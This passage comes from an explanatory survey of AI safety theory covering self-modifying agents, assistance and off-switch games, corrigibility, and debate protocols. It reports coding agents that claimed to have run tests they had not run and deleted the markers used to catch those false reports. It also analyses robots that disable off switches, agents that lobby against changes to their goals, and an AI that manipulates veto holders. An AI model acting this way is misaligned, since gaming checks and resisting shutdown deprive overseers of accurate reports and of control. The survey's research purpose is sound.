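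This small imprecision is enough to avoid paradox. Suppose an agent knew its exact probability for the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". It would then know whether the sentence was true and would have to change its probability to 1 or 0, but either value would make the agent wrong. An agent whose probability is exactly one half can instead be certain that this probability is between 0.49 and 0.51, while remaining unsure whether it is below one half.

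But no computer can run this system, and it doesn't settle how an agent should decide whether to build a successor. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of Gödel's difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics. Small doubts about each rewrite can also add up.

Logical induction is a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wanted to describe how to reason well before you've had time to work out every consequence of what you know. For example, you might know exactly how a program works but not what it will output after running for a year.

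*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of *Logical Induction*, treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Suppose the shares for a statement and its negation together always cost 90 cents. A trader could keep buying both and make 10 cents each time, since one of them must be worth a dollar. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount and using a strategy that can be computed efficiently.

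This requirement implies that a logical inductor learns to predict patterns in mathematics, often long before it could calculate the answers. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and comes to strongly trust its own reasoning. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for an agent that uses only proofs.

A logical inductor might take a very long time to become reliable, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. That may be fine for predicting mathematics, where it can learn from its mistakes, but it is more worrying for self-modification, where one early mistake could permanently change the agent's goals. Logical induction is also only a method for forming beliefs, so a designer would still need a rule for choosing actions.

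### Tiling agents that maximise utility

A property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to get rid of it, so the property repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved several tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. In their definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent.

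The agents use updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they learned which situation they were in. An ordinary agent might want to rewrite itself so that it will keep a promise even when breaking it would serve its goals better. An updateless agent already acts as if it had made the commitment, so it has less reason to rewrite itself.

One theorem assumes that an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every plan that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. For example, the agent can plan from the start to act as its modified version would have acted. The two plans have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with self-modification. However, no powerful agent could plan for every situation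 in one calculation, and an agent that did so would make no later decisions, so the question of whether to trust them would not arise.

A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, which can lead it to coordinate badly with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and may end up with $5. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to press green.

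Demski and his co-authors assume that such coordination problems don't arise and prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification either. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response and can't trigger further self-modifications. The agent must know how good its best later action will be without knowing which action it is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect even improved versions to be "woefully unrealistic".

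*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the chess-like assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, it can prefer self-modification by at most ε. This preference disappears completely only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for every later choice that a self-modification could affect. The result doesn't show that this will happen. Even with no error, the agent might be indifferent between keeping its code and changing it, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will choose.

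*Working through a small tiling result* suggests that agents that use proofs fail because they look for a proof of fixed length that all future proofs, however long, are trustworthy. It proposes dealing with new successors as they come along instead.

Tiling could also describe trust between people and an AI. Demski and his co-authors ask whether people would have any reason to wish that an AI of a certain design were different, which is close to asking whether the AI is Friendly. Their theorems don't settle this question, because they concern an agent that judges its later choices by its own utility function, which may be Unfriendly.

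A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, doubts that safety research has to solve the Löbian obstacle. The commenter accepts that the obstacle matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence, but would rather study systems in which the highest level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, because it may be easier to show that these systems have desirable properties.

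### Testing instead of proof

The self-improving systems built so far don't prove that their changes are improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes one such system. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits its own program to produce a new agent, which the system tests on programming tasks. The system keeps working agents in an archive, including some that score badly, because their descendants may do better. It then picks agents from the archive to modify next.

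The score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a procedure for comparing several attempted solutions. The language model and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents didn't change.

The experiments also produced the kind of failures that advocates of proof worry about. Some agents reported running tests they had not run. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one agent removed the markers they were using to detect false reports, which improved its score without fixing the problem.

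In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark performance doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. They propose judging an agent by all its descendants instead. This is a way to find better programmers, but it still relies on benchmark scores to decide what counts as better.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer self-modifying systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Engineers therefore can't study that procedure once and rely on it afterwards. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adds that even if a system never changes its goals, it can get worse at what its designers want while passing tests that only approximate what they want.

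## Agents that defer because they are uncertain what people want

An AI that preserves its goals through every rewrite also preserves any mistakes in them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes to build machines that never treat their goals as settled. His plan for "provably beneficial" AI has three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, state roughly like this:

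- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

People are bad at writing down what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. If a machine is certain of its objective, it learns nothing from people's objections and has a reason to stop them from switching it off, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that is unsure what people want can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong.

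### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a parameter θ describing the human's preferences, which the human knows and the robot does not;
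- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- the robot's initial probabilities for the different values of θ;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires rather than copy them. For example, if she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

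The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Suppose each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But suppose the robot starts out thinking every value of θ is equally likely and assumes she makes whatever is worth most to her. If she makes two paperclips, it will conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot will conclude that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

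Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can play optimally using only the current state and the probabilities the robot assigns to values of θ. This reduces the game to a planning problem for one agent with incomplete information. Such problems are much easier than general two-player problems, but still too hard to solve exactly in most realistic settings.

### The off-switch game

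In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
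- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Assume that the human is rational, so she allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise uses the switch. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0), meaning U or 0, whichever is larger. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The robot therefore never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. On average, acting yields 9 − 2 = 7, while waiting yields 9 because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

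This works because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off as by deferring to her. It also matters that the robot has no other way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had one, it might disable the switch, find out whether the action was good, and decide for itself.

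### Human error and obedience

People sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. Here is a worked example. An action gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise, and acting without asking would be worth more than switching off. The human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Then:

- acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L;
- waiting is worth p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eL.

Waiting is at least as good as acting only if

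e ≤ (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L).

With G = 10 and L = 20, the limit is 18 per cent when p is 0.9 and 2 per cent when p is 0.99. So if the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot waits for her at first but acts without asking once it is sure enough. The robot's job in an assistance game is to learn what people want, and it has less reason to defer as it learns more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a model where the human is more likely to err when little is at stake. Let the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

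σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot has a strong reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the human is discerning. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has almost no reason to wait, because its task is clear and the toddler could hardly tell whether it was driving badly.

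Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain about what people want than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so the loss might be very large for a superintelligence.

Later papers changed the model of human error. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human is rational with some probability and otherwise picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In their paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human reports her preferences to the robot, which uses them to train a model of what she wants. If she is rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she makes mistakes, it can leave the switch enabled only if its model represents uncertainty instead of outputting a single best estimate.

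Benavoli and colleagues add that some apparent mistakes come from the way developers collect preferences. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently next time. She then looks irrational to the machine, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

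Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that some disobedience is desirable. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, a human repeatedly gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is not, a robot that infers her preferences from all her orders can do better by disobeying some of them. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her.

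### Errors in the machine's own model

These results assume that the robot's probabilities are right. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, as before, and the robot gives the action a 99 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 20, it calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. But if the robot has misjudged the evidence, and a careful observer would put the chance of gaining at 60 per cent, acting loses 2 on average, while waiting would have gained 5.3. The robot is most likely to bypass its off switch when it is confident and mistaken, which is when the switch would be most useful.

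Milli and colleagues found that if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, a delivery robot whose model includes speed and fuel but not noise might dismiss an order to slow down at night as a mistake. Including irrelevant features makes a robot more obedient, so they suggest using a model with too many features rather than too few. They also propose testing the model by checking whether the robot would obey its first order. A robot that always adopts the preferences that best explain its orders should almost always do so, and if it wouldn't, its model is probably missing something the human cares about.

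*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a debate about whether disobedience in assistance games is a feature, as Milli and her co-authors suggest, or a bug. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that it is a bug. In one of his games, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, while a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1.

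The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it expects to gain at least 2. The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of games as a result, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She never gains more than 2 in a game, so she loses overall however well she plays. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot still expects more from carrying on than from stopping. Learning the true value of θ wouldn't help either, because the robot is wrong about what θ implies.

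Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which earns her 0.9 on average. He concludes that engineers should look for systems that are safe as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest contains errors. The earlier theorems require the robot's whole model of human preferences to be right, and if designers could be sure of that, they would have much less need for an off switch.

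An assistance game can also fail to produce obedience when the model is right. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent will respond properly to shutdown requests under four conditions:

- It can tell from its observations what the human values.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.
- It knows everything that the human has observed.

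These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. They are hard to meet, and the first removes the uncertainty that was supposed to make the agent defer.

A robot can be uncertain about its goal and still be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants A, so she puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she is working as if she were alone, it reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. If its initial probability for A was b, it becomes

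2b / (1 + b).

When b is less than one third, this is less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top. That completes the wrong shape, and no move by the human would have prevented it.

Their solution is a robot that assumes the human chooses her moves partly to inform it. A human who wanted B could have put her block on top, so a block at the side signals that she wants A. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals the human's goal in one step and leads to the best possible joint play. The result requires different preferences to lead to distinguishable actions, which is plausible when she is choosing among a few shapes but less so for everything people care about.

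### Private information

A superintelligence would know a great deal that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation.

Private information can give an AI a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. Suppose an AI can restart a server. The AI knows whether there is a backup, and the human knows whether a colleague is using the server. Each has a 50% chance of being true. Restarting is worth 10 if nobody is using the server. If someone is, it is worth 1 with a backup and −20 without one. If the AI always asks, the human allows the restart only when nobody is using the server, for an average of 5. If the AI restarts without asking when there is a backup, and asks otherwise, the average is 5.25. The best plan for both is therefore to let the AI bypass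 the human whenever there is a backup, which is half the time.

In this example the AI could tell her about the backup. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never reduces the pair's expected payoff. But they also find that allowing limited communication can make the AI defer less. A short message from the human may tell the AI enough to act alone in a case where it would otherwise have asked, so the pair can do better while the human has less control.

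### The shutdown problem

Another line of research tries to make an AI accept shutdown whatever it believes about human preferences. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research. The paper itself, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent this or to press the button itself. Any agents it builds should behave the same way, and it should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

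*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. The AI could take control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the explosion, which would leave it no reason to interfere. For example, an AI could be indifferent to shutdown if it received a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to earn by continuing.

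Indifference is fragile, though. Carey considers a robot that receives this compensation once it reaches the button. The robot accepts shutdown if going round the button would leave it at all worse off, but avoids the button if going round would leave it even slightly better off, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else. Soares and his co-authors reported that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

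*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent designed to be indifferent to changes in its goal. People can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Whenever they do, a balancing term adds exactly the utility that the agent would otherwise lose. In a simulation, the agent runs a car factory and at first values petrol cars more than electric ones. After its sixth action, people decide that they want electric cars and change its rewards. The agent spends resources on lobbying to delay this change if the balancing term is left out, but never lobbies when it is included.

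Holtman proves that his agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change. It therefore has no reason to influence changes to that function, but it also has no reason to maintain the terminal people use to make them. He lists remaining dangers, including that the agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts or build other agents without one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that the difficulty is general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on which other options are available. The agent also plans by working backwards from its last choice. Under these and a few other conditions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will try to prevent shutdown, and one that expects to achieve more by being off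 will try to cause it. Thornley also argues that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference between staying on and being off.

Giving the agent incomplete preferences might avoid the fragility that Carey found. Such an agent has no preference between shutdown and continuing, but doesn't regard them as equally good either. A small bonus for one option would sway an agent that regarded both as equally good, but need not sway one that can't compare them. Similarly, someone who can't decide between two careers may still be undecided after one employer offers an extra £10. However, the agent needs some other rule for choosing when it has no preference, and that rule has to be safe too.

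Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at a task can compensate for disobeying one. The AI would prefer to stop if the human says stop and to continue if she says continue. They acknowledge that this is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

### Nayebi's ordered utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a similar ordering to prove that an AI is corrigible. His theorem concerns a version of Garber's game in which the AI can also send the human a message. The AI's total utility is a weighted sum of five parts, in order of decreasing weight:

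1. **Deference.** The AI scores 1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points if it changes the probability that the off switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for side effects, which Nayebi measures by how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other objectives.
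5. **The task.** It scores between −B and B for how useful the outcome is.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅. Nayebi requires gaps between them, for example

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

He proves that with large enough gaps, an agent following the best policy always waits, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and minimises side effects. It pursues the task only within these limits.

To see how the proof works, suppose B is 1, side effects score either 0 or −1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the AI waits, its total is at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has side effects and fails at the task. If it acts without asking, its total is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so it always prefers to wait. The comparison between lying and telling the truth works the same way.

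In this argument, the AI defers because its designers have made deference worth more than everything that might conflict with it, not because it is uncertain about human preferences. It therefore keeps deferring even when it becomes more confident or the human makes mistakes. This avoids the main weakness of the off-switch theorem, but the difficulty is now in defining what counts as a true statement, a side effect or a working switch.

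Nayebi also allows for errors. Let ε be the amount by which the AI's policy falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. The probability that the AI acts without asking, lies or has avoidable side effects is then at most

ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example they are 1, 3 and 1, so an ε of 0.03 limits the probability of failure to 7 per cent. The largest error means the largest in any possible situation. Engineers normally measure a model's average error on test cases, which can be small even if the model is badly wrong in a rare situation.

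A further theorem covers many rounds and AIs that create other AIs with the same utilities, but its assumptions are very restrictive. Each margin must exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ / (1 − γ).

Nayebi states in the appendix that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the true limit is lower. Δ₃ is less than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, and γ less than 1/9. An AI with γ this low would give a reward two rounds away less than 1/80 of the weight of an immediate one.

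The limit on the probability of failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. One of its factors exceeds 400 million after ten rounds when γ is below 1/9, so the limit is useful only if the errors are minute. For AIs that look further ahead, Nayebi suggests capping the size of rewards, but the theorem as stated doesn't include this cap.

He also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will ever stop being corrigible, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He suggests ways to estimate each of the five utilities in current language models, but this doesn't show that a trained network would maximise their sum.

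### Corrigibility without benefit

Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to humans implies the other. A corrigible AI can do harm if, for example, an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The AI truthfully proposes the action and waits, and a careless overseer who approves everything lets it proceed. An AI can also benefit humans without being corrigible. Suppose the action is worth slightly more than 0 and shutting down is worth 0. The AI disables its off switch and acts without telling the human, who ends up better off.

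Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI's expected value to the human in a single round is not negative, given two further assumptions. The first is that the human shuts the AI down whenever, given what she knows, its action looks worse than stopping. The second is that immediate shutdown is harmless on average, which might be false for an AI that is running a power grid. The first assumption is a lot to ask of someone overseeing a superintelligence. Even if everything the AI tells her is true, she still has to understand it well enough to judge the plan.

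Over many rounds, Nayebi's guarantee of benefit covers almost no cases. It applies only if the expected value of every safe round is at least B. Since B is the most that any round can be worth, every safe round would need an expected value of exactly B, and the formula would then allow no error. A better guarantee may be possible, because this one assumes that immediate shutdown could be worth as much as B in every round.

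In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a benevolent AI might actively undermine human control. If an AI correctly valued everyone's welfare and was sure of both its goal and its competence, it would still see the human power to overrule it as a risk to that goal. Killing people would defeat its purpose, but it could reduce the risk without harming anyone much. If a thousand people out of eight billion hold the off switch, manipulating them affects one person in eight million, so the harm to them barely counts in a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. People might keep their veto but never have occasion to use it.

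Clark's argument assumes that the AI sees no value in being corrected. An AI that is uncertain of its goal would prefer that people keep their veto, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and those people are rational enough. But an AI in an assistance game becomes more certain of its goal as it learns, so it could value the veto at first and later see it as an obstacle.

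## Weak judges that check the answers of strong provers

A veto protects people only if they can tell when to use it, and a superintelligence's plans may be too long or too strange for anyone to judge unaided. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, offer some hope because they have proved that a weak judge can reach correct conclusions by questioning a far more powerful party that the judge doesn't trust.

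### Interactive proofs

Theorists call the powerful party the prover and the judge the verifier. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind judge that two balls have different colours. The judge holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees a difference can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, even a superintelligence can only guess, and its chance of answering correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

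This procedure is an interactive proof. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The prover may need unlimited computing power, but the verifier needs only polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

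Shamir's method rewrites the computation as algebra, so it needs a full description of every step. Many useful tasks include steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can inspect. A result "relativizes" if it holds for every oracle, and Shamir's result does not relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

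### Debating a million steps

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information.

To see why this helps, suppose that a ledger contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 transactions. Alice says that the final balance is £700, when it is really £600. Bob disagrees, and the judge has time to check only one addition. The debate goes like this:

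1. Alice states the balance at the halfway point, after 524,288 transactions.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake. If the halfway balance is wrong, he picks the first half. If it is right, he picks the second half, which starts with a correct balance and ends with a wrong one.
3. Alice states the balance in the middle of the half that Bob picked, and he chooses again.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, which always has a correct start and a wrong end. After 20 rounds a single transaction is left. The judge adds it to the previous balance and finds that the result is not what Alice claimed. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could still have disputed her answer, but every balance she stated would have been correct, so the last addition would have matched her claim whichever transaction the dispute ended on.

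This works for any computation whose individual steps the judge can check, as long as no step is random. Doubling the length adds only one round, so 100 rounds would cover 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Irving and his co-authors proved that debates of polynomial length can settle every problem in PSPACE. If H is the judge's verdict on a question q after statements x₀, x₁ and so on, Alice can win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

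In words, she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. This theorem, unlike Shamir's, relativizes. The judge needs no algebraic description of the computation, because Bob finds the mistake.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation carried out by a circuit of s logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge needs to read only the log₂ s bits of Bob's message and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, that is 23 bits.

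These theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy. Their proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said only experiments could show whether this is true in any particular setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and 74.4 per cent if not.

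The debaters in this experiment could not lie about a pixel, and their advantage over the judge came from seeing more, not from reasoning better. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that later experiments found some benefit when debaters had information that the judge lacked, but that this benefit had not carried over to experiments where the gap was small or absent. That is discouraging for superintelligence, whose main advantage might be better reasoning.

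### What "doubly efficient" adds

No real debater could argue about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because nobody could work out the correct balance at the halfway point. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore require that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, whatever the opponent does, and that the judge do far less work than the task itself requires. For example, Alice might draft a long contract and justify every passage in writing. Bob points to the passage he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that passage.

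People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol, described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), treats each human judgement as a probability. One debater, Alice, estimates the probability that a person would say yes. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines whether the debate continues with a yes or a no. If either number is truly random, the other debater can't rig the result. If Bob, the other debater, thinks an estimate is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then collects repeated human judgements on that step.

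The number of human judgements needed is 192d² log 100, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how much the final answer can change when human judgements change slightly. This number doesn't depend on the length of the task, so in principle there is no limit to how many judgements the method can save. But even when K is 1, a single disputed step needs about 20 million judgements. A tighter proof might greatly reduce this number.

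### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check. The ledger debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed part. But a dishonest debater with limited computing power can exploit this kind of debate. Beth Barnes reported the problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which, so he has to guess. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that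 interval into ten, and he has to guess again. The chance that he guesses correctly in all of the first five rounds is one in 100,000.

This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but can't find it. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is. The 2018 theorem still holds, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor the number.

### Prover-estimator debate

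A protocol first published in June 2025 lets Bob say that he is unsure where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. Bob first estimates the probability that the original claim is true. In each round:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to them, including how likely they are to be true together.
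3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim.

In the last round, a human judges whether Bob's estimate was right. Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of his errors, and loses when she is wrong.

In the example of the large number, Bob assigns a probability of zero to the claim that it is prime. He then says that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. This is consistent with his first estimate because it leaves no chance that all ten are true. To profit, Alice has to find a subclaim whose chance of being true is higher or lower than 90 per cent. She knows no more than Bob, so on average she gains nothing.

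However, Bob can also use doubt against an honest Alice by slightly lowering his probability for each subclaim. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small changes. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of them do. At least 2 of the 8 would have to be wrong for her claim to be false. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong studies among the 8 is at most 8ε. The chance that 2 or more are wrong is then at most half of that, or 4ε, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 12, the highest possible for 12 subclaims. The protocol works poorly for such proofs, and its designers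 suggest that debaters could instead give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims.

If Alice is honest, can answer all her subclaims and has a stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the debate. If she is dishonest, Bob can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can reduce by using more computation. This second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make the protocol useless for a question, but it doesn't help Alice win with a false answer.

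Stability also makes training practical. With 12 subclaims at each of five levels, a Bob who guessed where the flaw was would find it in one debate out of 12⁵, or 248,832. In prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates. But the upper bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, because he has to consider every combination of answers. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than 800 billion for twelve. Stability reduces the number of debates most when there are many subclaims, which is also when Bob's task is hardest.

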